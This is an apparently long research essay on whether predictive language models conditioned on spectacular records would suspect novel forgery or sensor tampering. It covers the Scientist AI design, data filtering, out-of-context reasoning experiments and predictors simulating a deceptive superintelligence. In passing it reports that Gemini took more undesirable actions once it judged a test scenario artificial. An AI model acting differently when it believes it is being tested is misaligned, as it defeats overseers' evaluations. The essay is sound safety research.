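Labels could also help researchers find out whether a predictor treats a document as genuine. Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested inserting labels at random points in the text, after a special marker. A researcher could then give the predictor the cure paper followed by the marker and see which web address it predicts. A humor site's address would suggest that the predictor doesn't treat the paper as genuine.

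#### Predicting the filter

Developers could instead try to produce a trusting model by deleting every report of forgery from the data. This might be simpler, but the predictor may still infer that forgeries happen and that reports of them never reach the dataset. Hubinger and colleagues, who suggest filtering as a way to make a condition seem less strange, warn that a predictor may learn to forecast the filter.

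The audit test wouldn't reveal this. If the predictor predicts that the filter will remove every audit that reports a forgery, it gives such a report a probability of zero, whether the probability it gives to forgery itself is 1% or 90%. The developers might believe they had trained the predictor to give forgery a low probability when they had only trained it not to predict reports of forgery.

### Claims and measurements

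The Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues that separates "source S asserted X" from "X is true", treats the tie between models differently. Its training objective has its only minimum at the Bayesian posterior given the training data. The prior gives every causal model in its set some positive weight, for instance by giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions.

Such an objective doesn't rule out every model but the simplest. If the posterior gives a sensor model a probability of one in a million, a predictor that ignores that model completely hasn't minimized the objective. The design also requires future events to follow the same causal mechanisms as past ones. This appears to exclude a hypothesis on which cameras simply start to record false images tomorrow, but to allow one on which a thief uses a screen that works like any other screen. The paper specifies a target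 but doesn't report a trained system, and it leaves efficient approximation of the posterior to future work.

The paper's guarantees are relative to the posterior, not to the truth. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the dataset contains enough information for the posterior to recognize the relevant dangers. If the posterior from honest records gives a novel forgery a probability of one in a trillion, a perfectly trained Scientist AI will too. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a summary by the Montreal nonprofit behind the project, limits the safety argument to the risk that the predictor develops hidden goals. It doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, and being fooled by a forged bank statement would be one.

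#### Epistemic caution

The part of the accuracy argument most relevant to forgery is a property that Bengio and colleagues call epistemic caution, which limits how often the predictor is confident when the posterior isn't. For a chosen level ρ, the predictor fails on a question if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same end. A predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every ρ, the share of people's questions on which it fails approaches zero with more training.

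Suppose ρ = 5%. With a prior of one in a million for the new method of forgery, the posterior probability of tampering for the billion-dollar statement was 10%. A predictor that gave tampering 1% would fail on this question. With a prior of one in a trillion, the posterior was about 1 in 9 million, and a predictor that gave tampering no probability would pass. Caution therefore helps only if the posterior probability of forgery is already substantial.

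It also applies to the range of questions as a whole. If one question in a million concerns a spectacular result, a predictor could be overconfident on every such question and still have a failure rate of only one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence can survive on rare questions, and compare it to a well-established theory that fails when an experiment reaches untested conditions. The proof also assumes that the predictor approaches the posterior on nearly all the questions people ask, which is a large part of what a skeptic would doubt.

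#### Facts as explanations of claims

One objection they consider is that most training data consist of claims, so the predictor may never learn what the factual form means. They reply that the predictor gets practice with that form whenever it considers "X is true" as an explanation for a claim. They also expect such facts to dominate the posterior, because one fact can explain many claims by different people. If a company really made a billion dollars, that explains its bank statement, the newspaper reports and the tax return.

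A forgery can also explain many claims at once. If the newspapers and the accountant all relied on the same forged statement, then "somebody forged the statement" explains their claims as simply as "the profit was real". So although this reasoning favors facts over isolated claims, it gives no reason to prefer a true profit over a successful fraud. Bengio and colleagues allow the posterior to include hidden strategic actors. They expect that if the evidence supported such an explanation, it would appear among those the system generates, where people could inspect it.

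#### When the instrument is wrong

Bengio and colleagues use the factual form for direct measurements, outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven statements. They would record the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward as something the society stated in 2025, so the predictor can give the claim itself almost no probability.

Conditioning on the dataset assumes that every recorded observation is true. This is a weak assumption for a claim, because the society did make the statement, whether or not it was true. The assumption can be much stronger for a measurement. Depending on how the record is worded, the system may assume that the instrument's reading was correct, even though it in effect treats people as sensors that can be wrong.

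The jammed wind gauge shows the difference. Suppose a calm day has a prior of 30% and a gale 1%, and one gauge in 1,000 is jammed at zero. There are also reports of fallen trees, which have a probability of 50% in a gale and 1 in 100,000 on a calm day. If the record is "the gauge showed zero", the odds of a gale against a calm day are

(0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 1 × 0.00001) = 5/3,

so the gale is the better explanation, at about 63%. If the record is "the wind speed was zero", the gale has a probability of zero however many trees fell. The predictor would have to blame something else, such as disease in the trees. A tampered gauge would have the same effect as a jammed one, except that whoever tampered with it could choose the reading.

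Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors in how the system sorts its records. They recommend checks that flag suspicious observations, and more uncertainty or abstention where safety is at stake. Such checks should catch many jammed gauges, but they are less likely to catch a forged reading that agrees with everything else. Bengio and colleagues also assume that nobody has selected the data adversarially. They argue that the claim form gives partial protection against planted text, because a planted document is evidence only that some source produced it. A false measurement in factual form doesn't have that protection.

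One remedy is to treat instruments as sources and write "camera 3 reported a diamond". The diamond then stays a hidden state, and the predictor can give probability to a screen. But this makes the objection about the factual form harder to answer, because Bengio and colleagues rely partly on scientific measurements to teach the predictor what that form means. If every instrument's reading becomes a claim, only computations and proofs, which aren't about diamonds, can teach that meaning directly.

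## The case that general knowledge of deception is enough

The argument for a trusting model is weakest for a predictor trained on much of the internet. Its data include descriptions of embezzlers, art forgers and double agents, their motives, and the cameras, scanners and bank computers they might interfere with. A good predictor also has to combine facts from different documents. Accident reports, for example, mix metallurgy with office politics, so a model that doesn't connect the two will predict the reports badly. When someone conditions such a predictor on a spectacularly good record, tampering is an obvious possible explanation.

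According to this argument, the predictor doesn't need to know how the tampering was done. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can be nearly certain of losing without being able to name the winning moves. Similarly, a predictor with only a vague idea of how a bank statement could be faked might still give a 10% probability that someone faked it. In the audit test, the auditor's report would have to name a method, but the predictor could get the method wrong and still be right that the statement was forged.

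### Deceivers that nobody has met

Hubinger and colleagues apply this reasoning to a hostile, superintelligent AI. If a user asks for a full solution to the AI alignment problem dated a year from now, the most likely author might be a deceptive AI that wants to manipulate the user. The training data need not contain such an AI, and the predictor need not be superintelligent, because even people can imagine one and what it might try to do. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher doing her best to act as a malign superintelligence would. Trusting her would be unwise, even though she has only human abilities. They conclude that models will predict malign superintelligences before any exist.

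Ordinary tampering is in one way easier to predict than a malign superintelligence, because forgers and cameras already exist and the predictor doesn't have to model a new kind of being. But the internet is full of stories and essays about malign AI, even though there is no record of a real one. Novel tampering hasn't even been described. The predictor would have to form the idea from what it knows about things like forgers and cameras, and the argument about superintelligence doesn't show that it will.

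### From non-zero to noticeable

The argument also depends on how much probability the predictor starts with. Hubinger and colleagues start from only a non-zero credence in superintelligent AI, but say that the posterior probability of a malign one should always exceed the prior. That can't be true for every record, because the posteriors have to average out to the prior:

Σᵣ P(r) · P(T | r) = P(T).

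Requesting a record makes a hostile AI more probable if such an AI is more likely than the alternatives to produce that record, and a finished solution to alignment is plausibly one such record. But the probability may still be very small after the increase. Suppose the predictor initially gives a probability of one in a billion to a hostile AI that would certainly produce the solution, and one in a million to people producing it unaided. Requesting the solution then makes the AI a million times more probable, but still only 0.1% likely. Hubinger and colleagues have a better reason for concern. They point out that uncertainty about what other AI labs are doing could make the starting probability quite high.

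A skeptic can press the same point about forgery, because knowing that something is possible is different from expecting it. A lawyer knows that anyone can forge a signature, and still reads contracts all day without suspecting forgery. General knowledge has to supply a number as well as a concept. One way to get a number is to split the event into parts that resemble things the predictor has read about:

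P(T) = P(someone tries) · P(new method | someone tries) · P(it works | new method).

For instance, one young company in 1,000 might have a founder who would forge its accounts, one such founder in 20 might use a new method, and one new method in ten might work. Multiplying these rates gives a prior of 5 in a million. With the earlier figures for the billion-dollar statement, the odds formula gives a posterior of about 36%.

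The result depends heavily on the three guesses. If each is ten times too high, the correct posterior is about 0.06%. The last guess is especially hard to make from text, because people mostly write about forgeries that somebody exposed. Still, this kind of estimate doesn't require any past case of the new method, and a predictor that has read about fraud, ambition and scanners has some basis for each guess.

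### Cities without microphones

Developers could try to prevent all this by removing the relevant knowledge. Paul Christiano argued against that approach in his exchange with John Maxwell about doctored data. He asked how a model could know a lot about human civilization without knowing that people can build a microphone. The possibility of microphones, he said, is consistent with everything else such a model would know about people and physics, while the possibility of invisible, untouchable cameras is not.

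The same reasoning applies to tricks. If developers deleted every mention of a screen fooling a camera from the training data, the possibility would still follow from the remaining facts about lenses and displays. Tiny machines that can fake a broken egg on demand fit much less well with the rest of what a model has learned about engineering. General knowledge can therefore favor some unseen tricks over others, which counting past cases can't do. However, a fact can follow from a model's training data without the model inferring it. Experiments on out-of-context reasoning test whether models make such inferences.

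In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk about the Scientist AI, Bengio (2025) gives a reason to expect that a predictor can at least represent tampering its training data never showed. Variables in older probabilistic models get their meaning from labeled examples, but in his design each variable gets its meaning from a sentence, so there are as many variables as things one can say. He argues that a model will generalize to properties it has never seen because it has seen other properties described in the same language. For example, "There is a screen in front of the camera" is a new combination of familiar words.

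A predictor that can represent a possibility may still not give it a sensible probability. Bengio, when asked which part of the program might be hardest, said he couldn't completely rule out that the meanings of the hidden variables would drift, and suggested testing for it. If the variable for "somebody faked this footage" came to mean "this footage looks fake", the model would give the best forgeries the lowest probability of being fake.

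Some models already distinguish between a fact and a document that states it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how often models accept a false fact from their prompt without attributing it to the prompt. For Qwen3-8B, an openly available model, the rate was 0.77 when the fact came as a plain sentence, but about 0.4 when it came as a news article or policy document. Training can easily remove this distinction. After reinforcement learning on other false facts, none presented as documents, the rate was at least 0.69 in every format. Attributing a claim to a document is also only a first step towards suspecting that somebody forged the document.

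### Fiction and the future

A predictor could also learn a great deal about tampering but associate it with fiction. Screens that fool cameras are common in heist films, so the predictor might predict one when continuing a film script but not when continuing a guard's log. The best reply is that much of what is written about deception is not fiction. Court judgments, audit manuals and histories of espionage describe real motives and methods, and a predictor needs that knowledge to continue such documents.

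Dates raise a closely related problem, because no training text comes from after the day the developers stopped collecting data, just as no training record shows a novel forgery. When the prompt is an article dated 2050, the predictor might forecast what people will write in 2050, or what somebody today would write while pretending it is 2050. Hubinger and colleagues thought in 2023 that models mostly did the second. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present even when they told it to write from a later date. This and its erratic judgments of which newspaper articles were authentic led them to believe, weakly, that the model treated text about the future as fiction. They had also planned to include an example in which a future date improved the model's answer, but dropped it when further tests convinced them the effect wasn't clearly real.

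They saw reasons a predictor might do better. Its data come from many dates, so it could expect more data from later dates. It can't be sure exactly when collection stopped, and developers often train a model further on newer text.

Newer experiments measure which year a model treats as the present. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) gave models phrases such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probabilities of "was" and "were" with those of "is", "are" and "will". The model's implied current year is the first year for which "is", "are" and "will" are more probable. In 13 models with only pre-training, it was on average about 10 months from the end of the training data. These models treat later years as the future.

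van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move the date. When a prompt told models that it was some other year, they stated the new year 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses moved to match only 1.7% of the time. By analogy, a model might agree that a bank statement could be forged and continue the text as if it were genuine. The analogy is loose, since verb tense is an ingrained habit of grammar and a forecast about an audit isn't.

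#### Too much suspicion

Recent chat models have also made the opposite mistake, treating genuine material as fake. On 17 November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince the model that the year was 2025 (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, he showed it genuine news articles and images, and it accused him of making them with generative AI. It also listed the "dead giveaways" in real Wikipedia entries. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model edited a factual newsletter as though it were fiction, partly because of the newsletter's date.

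The problem persisted for months. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* found that, in queries from February 2026, the model's written reasoning attributed real search results to satire, an alternate reality, a simulation, a test of the model or a faulty clock. The model nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway.

These cases show that a model can treat particular records as fabricated without having seen those fabrications before, but they are poor evidence that it will do so for good reasons. In most of the text Gemini 3 learned from, late 2025 was still in the future, so anything set then was speculation or fiction. The date seems to have prompted the suspicion, rather than any thought about who would gain from faking a Wikipedia entry. Developers had also trained Gemini 3 well beyond prediction, so it may not behave as a pure predictor would.

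#### Training on the past in order

Hubinger and colleagues think developers could train a model to predict the real future by labeling texts with their dates or by presenting the data in chronological order. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) offers some support for labeling. It found that models had less difficulty estimating the future when they were given the date of each text.

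Training in chronological order could also help with tampering. A predictor trained on data from 1995 before data from 2005 would encounter email fraud, then cloned cards, then faked video, and each time it would be penalized for having given the new trick too little probability, which would give it practice at expecting new tricks. But Hubinger and colleagues note that long gaps between successive batches of data give the predictor few examples of forecasting across a gap, while short gaps only give it practice at forecasting a short way ahead.

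### A stream with no forgeries in it

A predictor might have extensive knowledge of forgers and still exclude them from its forecasts because of what it has learned to predict. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a predictor that assumes a fixed source for its data, such as "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", with a general inductor, which treats the source as unknown and allows for every process that could have produced the data.

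Under the fixed idea, a bank statement dated 2027 must be a guess or fiction that somebody wrote by 2022, so the predictor gives no probability to a forger at work in 2027. The general inductor has no such restriction, and Hubinger and colleagues think it is probably the simplest way for a predictor to represent its data source. They would still prefer the fixed kind for safety, because a general inductor might also conclude that its data come from a simulation run by a hostile AI.

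The fixed idea could exclude forgeries of any date. Hubinger and colleagues discuss removing everything written by AI systems from the training data while keeping what people write about them. The aim is a model that knows AIs exist but never predicts that one wrote the text in front of it. Suppose developers had similarly checked that every bank statement in a dataset was genuine, but kept newspaper reports of fraud. A predictor could learn that forged statements exist but never appear in its data. It would then treat the billion-dollar statement as genuine, despite what it knew about forgers.

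Hubinger and colleagues doubt that their version would work, and two of their reasons also apply here. First, the filter has to be perfect, because a single AI-written text in the data contradicts "never". A predictor could still learn "almost never", which would leave forgery with a small probability. Second, a hostile AI could manipulate what people write. A forger can likewise get false figures past the filter by deceiving an honest journalist, whose article would genuinely record what she believed. They add that nobody understands how models generalize the details of data collection, so it is hard to say which idea of the source a given model will learn.

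Careful filtering could even make the collection process more noticeable. In a comment on the post by Hubinger and colleagues, Jacob Pfau argued that the more thoroughly developers clean their data, the more a model gains from understanding its own situation. Hubinger agreed that modeling how the data was curated is one way such understanding could improve predictions.

A network might not use any of its capacity on possibilities it never needed in training. Hubinger and colleagues raise this as a hope about the simulation hypothesis, and a skeptic could say the same about forgery. They answer that if a model has learned a very general way of searching for explanations, its search will include the possibility as a side effect.

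### Parodies, prompts and simulations

Even a predictor that readily doubts a record may not suspect tampering. The first page of a paper announcing a cure might be a parody, or something a user typed to see what the model would write. The more probability the predictor gives these explanations, the less it can give forgery. The figures in the table are invented, and each is the probability of an explanation multiplied by how likely that explanation is to produce the page. The last column shows the figures after the user has added records that fit the other two explanations equally well but make parodies and prompts a thousand times less probable.

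| Explanation | Figure, per million | What would probably follow | Probability | After the added records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | 100 | More of the prompt | 90% | 8% |
| Parody | 10 | A punch line | 9% | 0.8% |
| Novel forgery | 1 | A retraction, if anyone finds out | 0.9% | 83% |
| Real cure | 0.1 | Further trials | 0.09% | 8% |

Forgery is ten times as probable as a real cure throughout. At first, though, hardly any continuations would mention forgery, and a researcher who counted them might conclude that the model gave it no probability. Once the added records have nearly ruled out the other explanations, forgery gets most of the probability.

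The typed prompt is likely to be a strong competing explanation, because the internet already contains many prompts along with the text that models produced from them. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a model that correctly predicts what appears online might treat an unlikely page as part of a database of prompts, or as the work of an AI. When they asked GPT-3.5 for an article on the future of AI, the output ended by naming "an AI writer" as the author. When they asked for the author's name at the top, before the article was written, the model gave "Sophia". The change suggests that the model used the article's text as evidence of who wrote it, although its training data probably included many AI-written articles and developers had trained it to follow instructions.

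If the model concludes that it wrote the page itself, its forecast no longer has to match the state of the world. Any continuation is then a correct prediction, because whatever the model writes next is what it would have written next.

Flaws in a record can also suggest other explanations. If a video subtly violates the laws of physics, the predictor may take it for a scene from an animated film. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the user could give the predictor a second model's output, such as "this picture contains a dog", instead of the picture, so that it has no flawed details to notice.

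The simulation hypothesis is harder to remove, since anything a user could add to the record might also happen inside a simulation. Some additions even make the hypothesis more probable. If the record includes a very lucky result from a random number generator, a simulation set up to produce that result becomes a better explanation.

It matters which of these explanations a model adopts. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports that Gemini sometimes recognized that a test scenario was artificial and then took more of the actions the testers considered undesirable. It typically treated the scenario as a puzzle to solve by unconventional means, or as a simulation without consequences.

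### Easier to check than to fake

Users might try to rule out the prompt explanation by making their prompts look exactly like real documents. One proposal is to train a second model to tell real inputs from prompts, then use only the prompts it classifies as real. Hubinger and colleagues are skeptical because some content is much easier to check than to produce. Their example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Anyone can quickly check two candidate primes by multiplying them, but when they wrote, nobody had published the right ones, and finding them was far beyond existing computers.

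Suppose a user wants a predictor to treat a prompt as a document from 2070, and such a document would contain the two factors, which the user doesn't know. If the prompt contains wrong factors, the predictor can detect the fake by multiplying them. If the prompt omits them, the predictor can remain uncertain about what they are, but the absence of exactly the part that is hard to fake may itself suggest that the document is a prompt. Hubinger and colleagues therefore put more hope in a model that recognizes a prompt and still predicts what would follow if the document were real.

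The same asymmetry supports the case for general knowledge. A predictor can notice that a record fails a check without knowing how a forger works or being able to forge anything itself. For example, it could suspect a new kind of forgery because the totals in a bank statement don't add up. A correct pair of factors would also be strong evidence that an ordinary forger didn't produce the record, since such a forger couldn't have computed them. Neither point helps with a forgery that passes every check the predictor can make, such as the screen in the vault. In that case, the predictor can give probability to tampering only by using what it knows about motives and devices.

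### The right total on the wrong tricks

A predictor with general knowledge of deception might give deception as a whole a sensible probability and still miss the particular trick. Suppose it gives tampering a probability of 10% after the billion-dollar statement, and is then given a report that somebody phoned the bank, which confirmed the balance. Every familiar kind of forgery would have failed this check, but a new kind that reroutes the call would pass. If the predictor had given 1% to the new kind and 9% to familiar kinds, the probability of tampering is now about 1.1%. If it had given the same 10% entirely to familiar kinds, the probability is now zero, and the predictor is certain that the profit is real.

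*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) offers some evidence on how many cases general knowledge covers. The researchers briefed a language model on misinformation and had it judge claims about events after its training data ended. The briefing improved the model's judgement without making it cynical. The researchers also found that, without the briefing, general knowledge gave the model some basis for judging 122 of the 240 false claims, while it had no basis for judging 108.

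The share with no basis was between 55% and 63% for several events, including the 2024 Paris Olympics and the collapse of a bridge in Baltimore, but only 17% for the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum, an organization that had been the subject of conspiracy theories for years. This pattern suggests that general knowledge helps most with new deceptions that resemble old ones, though the evidence comes from false claims about news events rather than forged sensor readings.

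## Experiments on inferring what the training data leaves out

General knowledge of deception helps a predictor only if the predictor can reach conclusions that no training document states. In out-of-context reasoning, a model uses a fact that its training documents jointly imply, with none of those documents in its prompt. Most experiments on this ability involve harmless subjects such as cities and birth years, and some are much more relevant to forgery than others.

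### A city known only by its distances

In the best-known experiment, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (*Connecting the Dots*, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller dataset. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". Each training example stated only the distance or direction between a coded city and some other city. The researchers left out known cities within 2,000 km of the coded one and added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance, so no single example revealed the location.

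The researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5 and five of GPT-4, each on 25,225 examples, or about 5,000 per city. None of the examples asked which city a code stood for. When asked this, the GPT-3.5 models named the right city 56% of the time on average. The researchers also asked for a common local food, offering the right answer alongside four wrong ones from nearby countries. The models gave the right food an average probability of 57%, compared with 20% for random guessing.

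A model might say "Paris" just because Paris is famous, so the researchers measured how often each answer came up across questions about all the codes and used that as a baseline. For multiple-choice questions, the baseline was GPT-3.5 without the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models beat both baselines. An ordinary GPT-3.5 with up to 200 of the examples in its prompt did not, which suggests that the fine-tuned models worked out the cities during training and not while answering.

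A model trained only on records can therefore learn a hidden fact that appears in none of them. But this task was easier in two ways than inferring a forgery. Every training example began with a note that a GPS company uses code numbers for real cities, which indicated what kind of fact was missing. Thousands of examples also gave evidence about each city. A novel forgery leaves no such evidence in the data, except perhaps an unlabelled trace like the jeweller's puzzling insurance claim.

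In another of their tasks, each model was trained on the inputs and outputs of two rules, such as "subtract 1" and "multiply by 3", with no names for the rules and no hint that there were two. The GPT-3.5 models learned to imitate the outputs almost perfectly. When asked to pick the two rules from a list, they did better than the baseline but still poorly. The models could therefore predict the data well with little ability to describe the rules that produced it.

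A task with biased coins tested probabilities more directly. The researchers trained models on single flips and asked whether a coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. All the models favored 80%, but those trained on an 80% coin favored it more strongly. The researchers used the strength of this preference to correctly identify the training coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The evidence had moved the probabilities in the right direction from a bad starting point, so comparing two models was more informative than looking at either model's answer alone.

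### Distances the training never contained

The fine-tuned models could also forecast distances to cities that weren't in the training data. For cities at least 2,000 km away, the median error, averaged across runs, was 283 km for GPT-3.5 and about 180 km for GPT-4. The forecasts were worse for cities less than 2,000 km away. The training data contained no distances in that range except zero, when an example compared a coded city with itself. Treutlein and colleagues think the models probably had trouble producing distances unlike those they had trained on.

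This result matters more for forgery than the models' success at naming cities. A model could answer that City 50337 is Paris and still get its distance from Brussels badly wrong, although the distance follows from the answer. Models could thus infer the hidden fact without being able to forecast a kind of record that training never showed. Likewise, a predictor that has read thousands of audits, all clean, might say when asked that the billion-dollar statement is probably forged, and then forecast another clean audit. Van Adrichem and colleagues similarly found that models can accept a new date without changing their verb tenses.

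The split may be worse after narrow fine-tuning than in a predictor trained on varied text, because 25,000 examples in similar formats can build a strong habit. GPT-4 also did better than GPT-3.5 on the nearby cities. The researchers trained both models on four of their five tasks, using the same data and settings, and GPT-4 answered the indirect questions better in all four. In three of the four it was no better at the training task, so its advantage was in using what it had learned. The researchers couldn't attribute this advantage to size, because they didn't know how else the two models differed.

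Familiarity caused a different kind of error. When the coded city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 models took it for Istanbul, even though the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The researchers chose five famous cities to avoid this problem. They note that the models could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French city. Similarly, a predictor that has read about hundreds of altered ledgers might attribute the billion-dollar statement to an altered ledger, even when the other records better fit a screen in front of the scanner.

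### Facts that stay apart

To work out a new trick, a predictor has to combine facts learned from different documents. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, tested this using invented people with names such as "XenoGlimmer" and birth years from 1991 to 2010. They fine-tuned several small open models until the models could recall more than 90% of the training facts, then asked questions that required two facts.

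For example, one training sentence might give a person's birth year and another might state that XenoGlimmer was born the same year. Asked for XenoGlimmer's birth year, Llama 2 13B was right 5% of the time, the same as guessing among 20 years. It was right 6% of the time when the two facts were adjacent in the training text, and 100% of the time when both were in the prompt. Across six such tasks, accuracy was between 84.7% and 100% with the facts in the prompt, and close to chance with the facts only in the training data.

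Training on worked examples of the reasoning made little difference. Training the models to recall the relevant facts before answering helped in one task, where the facts were birth years, but not when the facts were relations between people. Hu and colleagues conclude that the models' main difficulty was retrieving the facts.

These results seem to conflict with those for the coded cities, but GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris and could use it once it had identified the city. Nothing else in the models' training concerned XenoGlimmer. Cameras and screens are more like Paris, because they appear in a huge number of documents and in many contexts. The experiment with invented people is therefore a better guide to tricks that depend on an obscure fact, such as a flaw mentioned once in a particular scanner's manual.

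Longer chains of facts are harder for models to combine. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 on facts about 500 invented people and on questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" The models had to answer without writing out the intermediate steps. After 20,000 training questions that each combined two facts, they answered 99.9% of new questions of that kind correctly. They needed ten times as many questions to learn to combine three facts, and 100 times as many, or two million, to learn to combine four. With much less training than that, accuracy on the longer chains stayed below 10%.

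The models needed so much training data mostly because there were so many possible combinations. When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two steps, the original 20,000 questions were enough for the models to learn to combine four facts. Introducing short chains before long ones also reduced the amount of data needed, though it remained substantial.

Inferring the screen trick takes several steps, from the thief's motive to the camera and from the camera to the light of a screen. A predictor that has to make the whole inference before its first word about an audit is in a similar position to these models. If it first writes a paragraph in which the auditor considers how someone could have faked the statement, it can draw intermediate steps from its own text. Sampling only the auditor's one-line verdict could therefore underestimate what the predictor can infer.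 Models the size of GPT-2 are also tiny by current standards, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers.

Models combine facts much more easily when the facts are in the prompt. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), Hu and colleagues gave 11 open models, with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters, two facts about three people or things and asked about a relationship that followed from them. In most settings, the larger models answered reliably, and they could do the same with new names. A user who mentions screens and cameras in the prompt may therefore get a good account of the trick, but she can't tell whether the predictor would have included them if she hadn't mentioned them.

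### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, examined the internals of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to find out how it learns such hidden facts. They repeated the experiments with coded cities and coded mathematical functions, and those in which a model learns to make consistently risky or cautious choices. They fine-tuned the model with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the original network.

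An adapter often did little more than add one fixed direction, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. The researchers also trained a steering vector without an adapter, and the model then answered many of the indirect questions correctly. They suggest that the original model already represented the relevant concept and that fine-tuning pushed its activity towards that representation.

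If so, out-of-context reasoning may often work by selecting a concept the model already has. A predictor would then find it easier to suspect forgery in general than to work out a method nobody has described. The evidence is strongest for the cautious choices, where the words most closely associated with the learned direction included "cautious" and "lowering". For codes such as "City 12345", the learned direction usually differed greatly from the one that leads from the code to the real name, so it is less clear what concept the model was using.

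In the same experiments, the model almost completely failed the indirect questions about cities and functions when it was trained with adapters in every layer. It did better when trained on the same data with an adapter in one well-chosen layer, which the researchers think is because it overfitted the training set less. Whether a network learns a deeper explanation of its records may therefore depend on choices that developers make for unrelated reasons, such as saving memory.

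### From a record back to its cause

The coded cities test whether a model can learn a hidden fact during training. Conditioning on a bank statement requires a different step, in which the model sees a new record and infers its cause from what it already knows. Philosophers call this abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, tested it with three fictitious chatbots:

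- Pangolin always answers in German.
- Albatross answers only "yes" or "no", and always chooses the wrong one.
- Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers describing each chatbot, and checked that none contained an example of the chatbot's behavior. They then gave the models conversations in which the assistant behaved like one of the chatbots, and asked the assistant for its name. They compared the probability of each name after the conversation with its probability without one. A test of forgery would need the same comparison between posterior and prior.

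GPT-4o gave Pangolin's name more often after seeing answers in German. It had trouble naming the other two chatbots, and GPT-4o mini had trouble naming all three. After seeing answers full of words beginning with vowels, GPT-4o was less likely to name Axolotl than before. Both models were better at describing the behavior they had seen than at connecting it to a name.

This setup is close to conditioning on a good record, except that the training data described every possible cause. It matches the case where text describes a trick but no record shows it. GPT-4o's failure with Axolotl suggests that a description may not be enough, because the model can recognize the behavior and have learned the description without connecting the two. A novel trick would be harder still to infer, since the model would have no description to retrieve.

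*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarizes a later, more impressive result from 2025, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds and found that it then behaved as if it were living in the nineteenth century. The date was the simplest explanation for many odd answers, and the model applied it far beyond birds. A predictor that generalized in the same way from a few odd bank statements might begin to give probability to tampering in statements of every kind. But it would still need those odd statements in its training data, and a dataset without tampering doesn't contain them.

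### Training without a subject

Other researchers delete a whole subject from the training data and test what the resulting model can do. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase.

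The researchers measured the effect with questions on related but less dangerous biology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would score 46% on the original benchmark, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone. In a second version of the test, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not harm their general abilities. They also resisted later attempts to restore the knowledge by training them on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed.

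However, the filtered models could still understand and use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. The researchers wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when they could read the abstracts. Similarly, a predictor whose data never mentioned a trick might recognize it at once in an auditor's report and still never predict such a report.

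Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medicine from the training data and tried to keep the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, but did about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. They removed only individual words and phrases for some models and whole documents for others. With words and phrases removed, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth when whole documents were removed.

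These results are evidence that a capable model won't always reconstruct what its developers delete. The filtered model had plenty of biology to reason from and still couldn't pass a medical exam. But medical exams mostly test facts that nobody could deduce, such as which drug doctors prescribe for a given condition. These facts resemble the arbitrary ones that Kalai and Vempala analyze. Deleting every mention of the screen trick should be less effective, because a model could deduce the trick.

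Filters for toxic or generally harmful text have worked less well than the filtering by O'Brien and colleagues, and models trained on the filtered text were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small number of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can show without such knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrower behaviors. A method of forgery looks like precise knowledge, while a readiness to doubt astonishing claims looks more like a tendency. If so, deleting reports of forgery would remove the methods but leave much of the readiness to doubt.

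#### How clean a filter can be

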